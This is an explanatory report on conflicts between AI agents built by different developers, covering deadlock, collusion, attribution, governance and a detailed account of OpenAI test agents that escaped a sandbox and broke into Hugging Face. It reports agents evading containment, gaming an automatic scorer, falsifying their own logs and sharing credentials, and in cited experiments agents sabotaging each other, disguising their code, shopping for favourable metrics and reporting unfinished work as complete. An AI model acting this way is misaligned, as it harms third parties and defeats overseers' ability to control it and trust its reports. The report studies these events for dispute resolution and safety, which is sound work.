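# Resolving conflicts between autonomous agents built by different AI developers

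## Which conflicts arise between different companies' agents, and who could settle them

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to pursue a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Most current agents are built around a large language model. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model reads the result and plans the next step. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and negotiate with suppliers. Their customers, suppliers and competitors use them too, and agents from different companies have begun to interact on shared systems. They sometimes interfere with each other or damage something that belongs to someone else.

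When agents from different companies conflict, no single body has general authority to establish the facts, stop the damage, decide who is at fault and order a remedy. Courts can do part of this, but slowly. Contracts, payment networks and the working practices of network engineers cover other parts, each within a limited area.

### A purchase with four companies in it

The following ordinary case is adapted from *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) for Australia's industry department. A company that needs server hardware sends a purchasing agent into an online marketplace where each supplier has a selling agent, and allows its agent to spend up to $20,000. Server maintenance stretches the negotiations over a few days. Meanwhile, someone at the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's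 permission system. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller's agent has done nothing unusual, and the seller may already be packing the servers.

Suppose that neither company built its own agent, and that they went to different suppliers for them. Four companies then have a part in the deal. The buyer and the seller are the operators, the companies that run the agents. The two firms that built the agents, or the models inside them, are the developers. Each operator here is also its agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Those two roles can come apart: if a bank offers its customers an assistant that pays their bills, the bank is the operator and the customer is the principal. (The owner of the marketplace makes a fifth company, and it turns out to matter.)

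Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that an AI agent is not a legal entity, so existing institutions can deal with its acts only through a person or a corporation, much as a licence plate links a car to its driver. Companies may disagree about which of them is responsible. Reid and colleagues attribute the bad purchase to how the buyer set up its permission system, but the buyer could reply that the developer should have built an agent that checks its limit before it commits. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes one developer warning its investors that it could face claims over its agents' autonomous actions "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent". Some banks have avoided the question by blocking outside agents from customer accounts.

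Deals with an agent on both sides are still uncommon. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers and financial firms and found that, as of mid-2026, companies seldom connect agents to one another on purpose. Walmart, for instance, uses agents from a firm called Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within fixed bounds, but for now people negotiate on the suppliers' side. A company may not notice when this changes. If a customer sends an agent to a help desk whose own agent was designed to serve people, two companies' agents end up dealing with each other without anyone having planned it.

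### Deadlock, collusion and harm

In a deadlock, agents block one another and none can finish its task. Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms a third party or gets around a rule that applies to them. Harm, the simplest of the three kinds of conflict, occurs when an agent's action damages someone else's systems, money or data, as in the server purchase.

This sorting goes by what an outsider would see. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents' objectives are identical, mixed or opposed. When people want cooperation, a failure to cooperate is miscoordination if the objectives are identical and conflict if they only partly overlap. When people want competition and the agents cooperate, the failure is collusion. The paper lists no failure to cooperate for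 agents with wholly opposed objectives, because they have no joint gain to miss.

Collusion means nearly the same thing in both schemes. The standard example is German petrol stations, which began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research that found margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Those algorithms were much simpler than today's agents, and the rise in margins is strong but indirect evidence of collusion.

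Deadlock can come from either of the first two failures. Two agents may want the same outcome and still block each other. Hammond and colleagues showed this in an experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, trained on different driving conventions. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Because the experiment was designed to create a clash, the failure rate is weak evidence of how often real agents would clash. It does show that two agents, each following its own rules correctly, may have no way to agree on a common rule in the moment. Two agents can also deadlock because each wants something the other holds, which is conflict as Hammond and colleagues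 use the term.

Harm fits Hammond and colleagues' definition of conflict worst. They count as conflict any outcome, among agents with mixed objectives, that falls short of the Pareto frontier, where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Lawsuits and wars fall short of it because both sides use up resources that a settlement would have saved. But if an agent pays double the going price for something, the seller gains what the buyer loses, and undoing the sale would leave the seller worse off. By this definition there is no conflict until the two companies start fighting over the money, although the buyer will disagree.

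Some harm involves no clash of aims. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a badly configured price-monitoring agent that accidentally swamps another company's service with requests. Hammond and colleagues treat such failures of competence separately from their three failure modes, which is reasonable if the aim is to design better agents. Sorting conflicts by their visible effects is more useful for settling disputes, because whoever or whatever decides the dispute starts with a stalled job or a damaged server and learns about the agents' objectives later, if ever.

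Who complains also depends on the type of conflict. In a deadlock, all the operators lose time and want it to end. When one party is harmed, only that party has reason to complain. Collusion may draw no complaints because, as Reid and colleagues observe, the companies whose agents collude usually profit from it, and the cost falls on consumers who never see the agents at work.

### What "resolving" a conflict involves

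Resolving a conflict involves at least six separate acts, and the server purchase requires all of them.

| Job | In the server purchase |
|---|---|
| Detecting | Someone at the buyer notices an order above the limit |
| Stopping | The buyer suspends its agent and the seller holds the shipment |
| Attributing | Records show which agent accepted which terms, and who built and ran it |
| Deciding fault | An adjudicator rules on whether the agent's acceptance binds the buyer |
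| Giving a remedy | The seller takes the servers back, or the buyer pays up |
| Learning | Other companies hear of the flaw and make their agents recheck limits |

One body rarely does all six, mainly because they require different powers and information. Stopping an agent takes access and speed, but it doesn't require knowing whose agent it is. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack. But as Chocron and colleagues recount, the agents were identified as OpenAI's only when Hugging Face's investigation connected with a separate one at OpenAI.

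Attribution means establishing which agent acted and who built and ran it. This is hard because the evidence is split between the victim and the developer that hosts the model. The victim sees the requests, the source accounts and the damage. The developer has logs tied to a customer's account, but they show only the calls to the model, not what the agent did with the answers. Neither side can link the act to the account from its own records. For any one incident, investigators can still make the link by combining platform records, payment trails and legal process. Chocron and colleagues doubt that this scales, since every incident needs its own investigation across several companies, with separate permissions and delays, and agents can produce incidents faster than people can reconstruct them.

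Even with perfect records, it may be impossible to identify a culprit. Reid and colleagues distinguish three cases. In the first, parts of the chain of events are missing. In the second, the chain is complete but the decisive step is hard to find. In the third, there is no decisive step, because the damage resulted from many individually reasonable actions. Attribution can then produce only a list of participants. Someone still has to decide how to share the loss among them, which requires a judgement about rules and fairness that cannot be read from the logs.

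Technical proposals tend to leave out deciding who is at fault. Chan and colleagues sort the infrastructure that agents need into three functions: attributing actions, shaping interactions, and detecting and remedying harmful actions. Of the six jobs, their list covers detection, attribution and remedy quite well. It includes incident reporting and rollback as separate tools for the third function. A rollback undoes what an agent did, but Chan and colleagues note that when to undo a decision is a separate question. They don't include deciding fault, presumably because they expect courts and other existing institutions to do it once those institutions know whom to address.

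An operator's control over its agent puts it in a good position to detect and stop trouble, but also makes it a poor judge of its own liability. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) applies this caution even inside a single organisation, separating the agents that do the work from those that produce the evidence, and both from audit and from management's response. A company that candidly reports its own mistake may be giving evidence to whoever decides fault, so the body that assigns blame is badly placed to collect such reports. Hammond and colleagues expect private companies to build communication protocols, which earn revenue by making agents more useful, but to undersupply tools for reporting incidents and monitoring agents.

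### One owner, several owners, nobody in charge

Almost all of this is easier when one organisation runs every agent involved. Escalation means passing a conflict to a party with more authority, and in this setting the obvious party is a manager, who can order a stop, read the logs on both sides and reverse the damage without asking anyone. Reid and colleagues call this setting singular governance and define it by the organisation's "unilateral reach" over the whole system.

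It takes a common operator to get this reach. A common developer is neither necessary nor enough, as an episode from the AI Village illustrates. The Village is a public experiment in which one non-profit project runs agents based on models from several companies in a shared digital workspace. In mid-2025 a model from OpenAI, o3, invented a contact list of 93 people while helping to organise an event. A Claude model from Anthropic, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a plausible name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents hunted for it for four days, while humans told them repeatedly that there was no such list. Then a person stepped in and ended the search. Much later the operator banned o3 from the Village altogether. The agents came from rival developers, yet nobody had to negotiate with OpenAI or Anthropic, because the project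 owned the workspace. (Even a single owner can fumble a stop. If an agent has started helper agents of its own, shutting down the first may leave the helpers running.)

Once the agents have different operators, that authority ends at the company boundary. Reid and colleagues single out two obstacles. Each company keeps its own logs, identity records and monitoring, which are not connected to the other's by default. And once an agent has made a commitment or handed over data, its operator cannot reverse this without the other side's cooperation, a contractual procedure or a court, all of which work at human or legal speed. Testing beforehand has not solved these problems either. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva found in a 2025 essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, that safety work concentrated on one company's agents at a time and that no framework required or enabled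 laboratories to test how their agents behave together.

In the second setting, federated governance, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment under common rules, which they negotiate among themselves or accept from a mediator such as a marketplace. Reid and colleagues compare it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which passes between two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because an international framework covers both. The agreement can name an arbitrator, define what counts as evidence and allow a period for cancellation. Without such terms, each principal will insist that its own agent behaved correctly, and they will have no agreed way to settle the dispute.

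In the third setting, open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no common rules and nobody to vouch for either side. It can be impossible to find out who is to blame. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human principals. According to Reid and colleagues, companies that want to respond together to a spreading failure have no forum to meet in and no legal protection for acting jointly. Each company can only treat every stranger's agent as a possible adversary.

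### Five questions for any arrangement

The three settings are a good first way to sort conflicts, but marketplaces, courts and engineers' mailing lists can all claim to settle conflicts between separate owners, and they do it very differently. Five questions help distinguish them: did the parties have a contract before the conflict began, who holds the evidence, who decides, how quickly do they decide compared with how quickly the damage spreads, and what makes the loser comply?

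The dispute over the server purchase is fairly easy to settle. Both companies accepted the marketplace's terms when they joined. The buyer's permission system records when the limit changed, the seller has records of what its agent agreed to, and the marketplace has presumably logged the deal. The practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process, which runs at human speed. That is acceptable for a server purchase but would be too slow for an agent deleting files. A trader that ignores the ruling risks losing its place in the marketplace, which would cost most traders more than one bad sale.

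When two agents find each other on the open web instead of through a marketplace, the buyer and seller have no agreed judge and no shared log. They may still have a contract, if a court agrees that the agents were able to make one. Each party holds half the evidence and has a reason to withhold it. Only a court can compel either of them, and the buyer must first find out which company it dealt with.

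## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI is one of Hugging Face's customers, so the two companies already had a contract of some kind when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform in July 2026. The contract's only visible role in what followed was to give OpenAI a reason to get in touch. The companies had no shared log and no agreed judge, and for nine days neither knew whose agents were responsible.

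OpenAI was running the agents through an internal test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, with some safeguards off to see the full extent of their abilities. The agents escaped from their isolated test environment, used an improvised message board to share what they learned, and got into Hugging Face's systems using leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws.

### What each company knew, and when

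This section draws mainly on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The dates of the contacts below come from the OpenAI report.

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service. They rebuild it and resume the tests |
| 8 to 10 | | Agents reach the internet and find leaked Hugging Face credentials |
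| 11 to 13 | Agents run code on its servers. Staff cut them off on the 13th | The tests continue |
| 16 | Announces the attack, attacker unknown, and says it has told law enforcement | |
| 17 | | Having learned of the attack, asks as a customer whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | | A security alert leads staff to agents at work inside OpenAI's own systems. They begin to stop the tests |
| 20 | Replies that it has already replaced two of the credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts Hugging Face to have them replaced |
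| 21 | | Announces that its models were responsible |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had also accessed five customer datasets. The company found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials without knowing who had attacked it.

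Some of the dates vary between accounts. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the start of the attack to 9 July, while OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July. The two accounts probably count from different events, because on 9 July the agents took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and they later used it to launch the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises a talk OpenAI gave in August at the Black Hat security conference, dates the first contact to 16 July. The technical report gives 17 July, which is probably more reliable because the report is later and more detailed.

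More importantly, the accounts also differ on who discovered what. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its own security team had discovered the activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says OpenAI claimed that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. According to the technical report, each version is partly right. OpenAI's own monitoring did raise an alert on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, but that alert concerned agents attacking OpenAI itself. The two companies found the link to the earlier attack only when they talked.

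### How OpenAI found out that it was responsible

By Willison's account, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. According to OpenAI's report, the agents had been storing files in somebody's account at a third company. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files on 20 July and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and said that its own investigation had turned up the same storage account and the hostname of an OpenAI server.

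Those three matches are strong evidence, but nobody had planned to compare evidence, and the discovery came from a routine request. If the agents had left the credentials somewhere else, the two investigations could have continued separately for much longer, each with only half of the record.

The easiest missed chance to identify the source of the attack came on 17 July, when OpenAI asked whether the attack had affected its data. Apparently nobody asked whether the attack had come from OpenAI. If Hugging Face had noticed the hostname by then, asking OpenAI directly could have produced the answer three days earlier. Publishing the attacker's traces with the 16 July disclosure might have had the same effect, since OpenAI would have recognised its own server. A victim may hesitate to publish another company's hostname, because doing so looks like an accusation. A confidential exchange in which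 companies compare such traces would avoid this problem.

Three days would also have mattered to OpenAI, because the agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters on 19 July. Hugging Face had protected itself by cutting the agents off, but only someone who knew whose agents they were could stop them at the source.

OpenAI could also have acted on its own warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June an alert led responders to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had administrator control of an internal service. The people leading that response did not understand how significant the message board was, and the tests resumed two days later.

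OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since deployed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes how OpenAI improved the monitor with hindsight from this investigation. And staff did get an alert on 27 June, but they carried on after looking into it and understanding roughly where it came from.

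### Why hosted models refused to analyse the attack

Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, too many to read by hand. It first tried leading commercial models hosted by their developers. Forlini identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They refused a large part of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the developers' safety filters could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone preparing one.

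So the team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, without a developer's filter. Running the model in-house also kept the logs, which referred to stolen credentials, on Hugging Face's own servers. Hugging Face estimates that the AI analysis did in hours what would normally take days.

The filters are justified because any attacker can claim to be a defender, and Hugging Face said explicitly that it was not arguing against them. OpenAI addresses the problem with a trusted-access programme that gives approved security teams use of its models with fewer restrictions, which Hugging Face joined after the attack. Joining helps a company with later incidents, but one that has not enrolled is unlikely to complete the vetting during an attack. Hugging Face advises other companies to test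 a capable model on their own hardware before they need it.

Vetting has a further weakness when the attacker is another company's agent. In mid-July Hugging Face did not know whose model it was facing. A victim in that position who uses a hosted model to analyse the evidence may be handing it to the company whose agent attacked them, and may need that company's permission to do the analysis.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

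METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of what the agents did. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 logs of individual agents, including the models' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model that led the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

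METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Some 95% of those involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, partly because many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. OpenAI had first described them as going after the test's solutions.

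Two of the findings make it harder to settle disputes from agents' logs. First, the agents had learned to falsify their own logs by making them show one command while a different one ran. METR found this in about 7% of the logs. Every case it found was a small and obvious test, but more skilful tampering would be harder to spot. Second, most of the logs were so long that METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. (OpenAI had to switch off its safety filters for METR too.) METR reports that Sol was often unreliable and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that METR could not rule out deliberate deception.

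METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions beforehand: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI requested the last question. It also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which left out both the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The two agreed not to cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how much damage was done, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were. METR's fact-finding was good, but a judge deciding whether OpenAI had been careless would start with almost exactly these excluded matters, and on those the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account.

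OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to describe the terms of the arrangement and to state whether important information was missing. It states that, apart from redactions marked in the text, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and gave feedback on emphasis and tone, some of which METR adopted.

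The most useful criticism of these terms is in one of METR's footnotes. METR admits there that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future, and that these considerations affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, and there is no reason to doubt its sincerity, but an investigator who depends on future invitations is less independent than an inspector who doesn't need one.

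However, the inspector may get less than METR, which had over a thousand unredacted logs within three weeks. California's attorney general, who can issue subpoenas, complained in November that OpenAI had supplied little beyond public material and redacted messages.

### Who has claimed the right to judge

The two companies dealt with each other amicably. OpenAI headed its announcement by saying they were partnering to address the incident, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, contributed a friendly quotation. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Delangue also said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The agents' behaviour may have made it easier to stay on good terms. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to its cloud systems,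 they used a mode that only simulates the result. OpenAI's announcement lists five actions, which include a joint investigation and trusted access for Hugging Face but not compensation.

OpenAI reviewed its own conduct with outside advisers, and its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. AI executives pressed the company for more detail. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a public technical report but had not given a date. OpenAI published the report a month later.

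Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. The Record could not establish whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint after finding out, and the FBI declined to comment to Forlini. A prosecution looks unlikely because hacking laws generally require a person who intended to break in, and no one at OpenAI seems to have intended it. The agents arguably did, but they are not legal persons.

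California has made the most formal claim to the right to judge the attack. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses and without proper oversight. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

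OpenAI replied that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By early December there was no report of a ruling.

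The suit has made public that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as well as restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. The total is hard to estimate because it depends partly on how a court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would come to $400,000, about the value of the model access METR used during its six days. A count based on misled customers would give a far larger figure. In either case, the court orders Bonta wants would force OpenAI to change how it tests models, and they probably matter more to the company than the money.

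The plaintiff in the case is the People of the State of California, and Hugging Face is not a party. The court has to decide what OpenAI owed the public. OpenAI and Hugging Face still have to settle between themselves what OpenAI owes Hugging Face.

### The case for a mediator

JAMS, a firm that provides mediators and arbitrators, thinks companies in this position need a better option than silence or a lawsuit. Its *AI-on-AI Incidents* argues that litigation assumes a fairly clear chain of causes, a party with the knowledge and incentive to explain fully what happened, and a harm that money can repair. The Hugging Face incident fits none of these assumptions well. Only a few engineers understand the causes, each company will describe its own conduct favourably, and damages do nothing to prevent the next escape. A mediator could bring in neutral experts to help both sides agree on what happened.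 The companies could then commit to rules for testing, notifying each other, and giving defenders access to capable models in an emergency.

JAMS sells the service it recommends, but it is right about the need for an agreed procedure for notifying each other, which the two companies lacked on 17 July. Its point about favourable accounts is weaker, because a mediator, unlike a court, cannot compel anyone to hand over documents or testify under oath. The companies also managed much of what JAMS proposes on their own. Within about a week of the admission, OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's technical account of the attack and opened its trusted-access programme to the company. They were on good terms and had no public quarrel over money. A mediator would have more to do between rivals who blamed each other, although such rivals are also the most likely to refuse mediation.

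The standard objection to private settlement, that it hides the lessons from everyone else, is strong here. Suppose OpenAI had recognised its own agents on 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The two companies could have settled in confidence, and Hugging Face might have published a short notice about a security problem it had fixed. Other AI developers would not have learned that hundreds of agents could organise an attack that no human had ordered, and other defenders would not have learned that hosted models might fail them during one. The gap between 80 incidents and 27 suggests that when companies decide for themselves what to publish, they disclose only some of what they know.

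JAMS concedes that mediation cannot replace forensic investigation, mandatory reporting or the rights of third parties. That answers the objection only where a law already requires a report or a regulator is already asking questions. Otherwise a confidential settlement may be the only outcome, and JAMS considers it an advantage that the parties could keep proprietary detail out of the public record. The parties could agree to publish the experts' account as part of the settlement, but both would have to want that, and the companies with the most to learn from the account would have no say.

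## Agents with incompatible tasks on a shared system

In the Hugging Face attack, one company's agents damaged another company's servers. Agents from two companies can also block each other without any break-in, while each does exactly what its operator asked. This can happen when both need the same resource at the same moment, a problem that computer scientists have studied since the 1960s and can reliably solve. It can also happen when the two tasks contradict each other. No technical fix can then satisfy both operators, because only one task can succeed.

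### How a deadlock forms

Suppose a retailer and a haulage firm both run agents on a warehouse's booking system. To arrange a shipment, an agent has to lock the records for the stock and a loading bay so that nobody else can change them halfway through. The retailer's agent locks the stock record and then requests the bay. The haulier's agent locks the bay record and then requests the stock. If they start at about the same time, each can lock the record the other needs, and both then wait indefinitely.

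In 1971, Edward Coffman and two colleagues set out the four conditions that a deadlock requires. All four must hold at once, so removing any one prevents deadlock.

| Condition | In the warehouse | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use | Only one agent at a time can lock a record | Let agents share the record, where that is safe |
| Holding while waiting | The retailer's agent keeps the stock while it waits for the bay | Time limit: an agent that has waited too long releases everything and starts again |
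| No forced release | The booking system never takes a lock away | Expiring locks, or priority for one agent over the other |
| Circular waiting | The retailer's agent waits for the haulier's, which waits for the retailer's | Fixed order: every agent locks the stock before the bay |

The fixed order is the neatest solution. The haulier's agent would find the stock locked and wait without having taken the bay, so the retailer's agent could finish. But this works only if somebody chooses the order and both agents follow it.

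Time limits can cause problems when each company sets its own. If both choose sixty seconds, both agents may release what they hold and try again at the same moment, then collide again. Computer scientists call this livelock, where the agents keep reacting to each other and neither makes progress. A random delay before each new attempt usually fixes it. If the limits differ, the agent with the shorter one gives way every time, so each company has a reason to lengthen its own limit, which makes deadlocks last longer.

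Expiring locks and priority both require someone with authority over the booking system. A lock that expires after ten minutes works for ordinary software, but an AI agent may spend an hour on one step. If the agent then continues as though it still held the lock, it can overwrite the next holder's work. Priority requires someone to rank the two companies, and neither will accept a ranking made by the other.

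The warehouse owner can settle all of this by making its rules a condition of using the system. Without an owner, the companies have to negotiate the rules, and they can fail to agree on those too, as telephone and internet companies have on the terms for connecting their networks.

### Whether AI agents follow the cures

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, tested language models on the classic teaching example of deadlock. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If all of them pick up the fork on their left, nobody eats. With five copies of one model at the table, acting simultaneously and unable to talk, the share of runs that deadlocked ranged from 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 90% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that moved at random deadlocked in 13%. (The count is a little harsh. It includes any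 moment when every fork is taken and nobody has two, although an agent could still put its fork down.)

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had failed most, one extra paragraph of instructions prevented deadlock in all 20 runs. It told odd- and even-numbered agents to reach for different forks first. Letting the agents exchange three rounds of messages before each move worked equally well, but took four to five times as many calls to the model. A single round hardly helped, probably because the agents announced their plans simultaneously and could not revise them.

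Caution can also cause deadlock. Even when the agents took turns, which should make the problem easy, Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 60% of runs, largely because it chose to wait so often.

The researchers wrote the instructions for every agent in their study, but nobody can do that for two companies' agents. The owner of a shared system could still publish an ordering rule, and most operators would probably comply, because following it would barely inconvenience them and breaking it would gain them nothing.

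### Agents that keep each other busy

Agents reacting to one another can tie up a shared system as thoroughly as a deadlock. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They began submitting requests up to 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

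*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a message loop between two agents that a researcher started on purpose. In February 2026, the team gave a group of agents email accounts, a chat server and largely unrestricted control of their own virtual machines, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them. One researcher, who owned neither Ash nor Flux, told the two agents to answer each other's messages with a comment and a follow-up question. The agents did this for about an hour, during which they designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested, and then shut down the scheduled jobs behind the exchange. Flux had also set up a job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

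In another test, a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file that changed every time Ash checked it. Ash started two background programs with no stopping point and reported that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources, but it left both programs running.

Ash and Flux belonged to the same laboratory and both ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A loop between two companies' agents should be easier to end than a deadlock, because either company can end it alone by limiting how many messages its agent can send or how much money it can spend. But the companies first have to notice the loop, and they have little reason to look for one when an agent reports success.

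### Three agents, three programming languages

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment inspired by something it had seen in real use. It instructed three copies of one Claude model, working on a shared machine, to each rewrite the same Python program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model version tested, and each run lasted four hours.

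None of the solutions to deadlock would help much here. A fixed order would let the agents take turns, but each would then replace the previous agent's work.

With every version, the agents soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them, and they retaliated. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed each other's programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four types: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; truce, where all agreed to stop or agreed on another solution; and no settlement.

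How the runs ended depended heavily on the model version. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Anthropic suspects that the outcome depends partly on whether a model considers what the other agents are trying to do. General ability is not enough, since the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. Anthropic varied only the model and did not test a rule, a mediator or tighter permissions, any of which might have made as much difference.

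A truce stopped the damage but usually left the original conflict unresolved. The agents typically removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they also held a performance contest between the languages. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two lost and conceded, abandoning their users' instructions. A company whose agent conceded to a competitor's might well refuse to honour the result.

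All three agents were copies of one developer's model, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about rival developers' agents, and it could understate or overstate how much they would conflict. Copies may find it easier to predict one another and make peace, but they also tend to make the same move at the same moment. In another Anthropic test, for example, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared project the same name. The three agents also had administrator rights on the shared machine, which a company would rarely give a competitor. Without those rights, they could not have disabled each other's accounts.

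### Agents from different developers

The company Emergence AI has run agents from four developers together for much longer. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated towns in which ten agents lived for 15 days, had to earn the energy they needed to survive, and could vote on new rules. Four towns each ran on a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini, or xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. A fifth town mixed all four models.

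Only three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived. Two of its three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 recorded thefts, assaults and arson attacks, while its two Claude agents committed three in 8,168 actions. Grok's behavior changed the most in the mixed town, where violations made up 0.4% of its actions, compared with 4.6% in the all-Grok town.

Emergence AI's original announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, made a stronger claim about the Claude agents, saying that they had adopted "coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" when placed among other models. The paper's figures only weakly support this, since all three violations came from one agent. The announcement also reported 352 crimes in the mixed town, while the paper reports 237. Both describe one representative run per town, and Akkil and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions from these runs. The results support the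 conclusion that a model can behave differently among other developers' models, but are not enough to predict how.

Every agent had seen the ban on theft, violence and arson in its general instructions and in the tool descriptions, but the tools for committing them still worked. The rule about forks succeeded because no philosopher gained by breaking it, whereas a thief in the town gained compute credits, the town's currency. Akkil and colleagues recommend that the software block forbidden actions, whatever the agent decides. Voting by the agents did not help much. Agents in the mixed town cast the most votes, but only about 55% were in favour, and a proposal needed 70% to pass.

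*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to make cooperation in each player's own interest. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played four games in which each player does better by being selfish, although all would gain from cooperating. In the simplest, the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each model's instructions were to maximise its own points.

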